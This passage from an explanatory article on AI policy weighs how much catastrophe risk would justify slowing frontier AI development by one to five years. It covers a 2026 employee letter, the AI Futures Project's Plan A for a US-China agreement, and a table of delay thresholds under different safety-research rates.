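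*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, challenges the common argument that a country has to build dangerous AI because its rivals will. Readers can use its sliders to set their own probability of catastrophe. The example above supports the essay's title when that probability is 50 or 95 percent, but not when it is 20 percent or below, because each country then gains by advancing regardless of what the other does.

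### The delays that people asked for in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Their letter did not specify how long any slowdown should last.

The AI Futures Project responded with domestic proposals that could use up to the year or so a rival would need to catch up. Its earlier plan for an international agreement, Plan A, goes much further. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for alignment research, interpretability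 and testing.

The next table shows the starting risk of catastrophe at which a delay of one, two or five years would be best for a planner without rivals, according to the models of optimal delay. It covers two cases, in which safety research removes either 10 or 50 percent of the remaining risk each year. At a higher starting risk, the planner would want to wait longer.

| What the planner counts | 10% progress: one year | Two years | Five years | 50% progress: one year | Two years | Five years |
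|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival, 0.1% yearly background hazard | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| Jones's baseline | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Jones's baseline, AI halves death rates | 5.8% | 6.4% | 8.6% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 29% |
| Existing people, no discounting | 21% | 23% | 32% | 6.8% | 13.5% | No risk is high enough |

A 1 percent risk of catastrophe justifies a one-year delay only for planners who care mainly about survival or growth, and in most cases only if safety research is fast. A 10 percent risk, the latest median estimate among AI researchers, justifies a delay of at least a year in every case except when planners care mainly about existing people and safety research is slow. At 50 percent, all of these planners would want a delay longer than the two years Amodei hopes for.

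The AI Futures Project's post focuses on minimising existential risk, so the top row of the table comes closest to its aim. On that view, a risk of a few percent justifies a slowdown of a year or two, and the group's 75 percent estimate is far higher than needed to justify its domestic proposals. A five-year slowdown is harder to justify if safety research works quickly. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual share of computing power removes 64 percent of the later hazard, which is faster than either rate in the table.

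Rivals limit how long a country can pause. In Gan's baseline, the leader can pause alone for one year, so it needs an agreement only for the second year of Amodei's range. A five-year pause would outlast every agreement in Gan's examples, the longest of which holds for less than 32 months. Plan A includes audited data centres and declared computing power, which might make monitoring cheap enough for a longer agreement to hold, but nobody has yet tested such a system between two countries.
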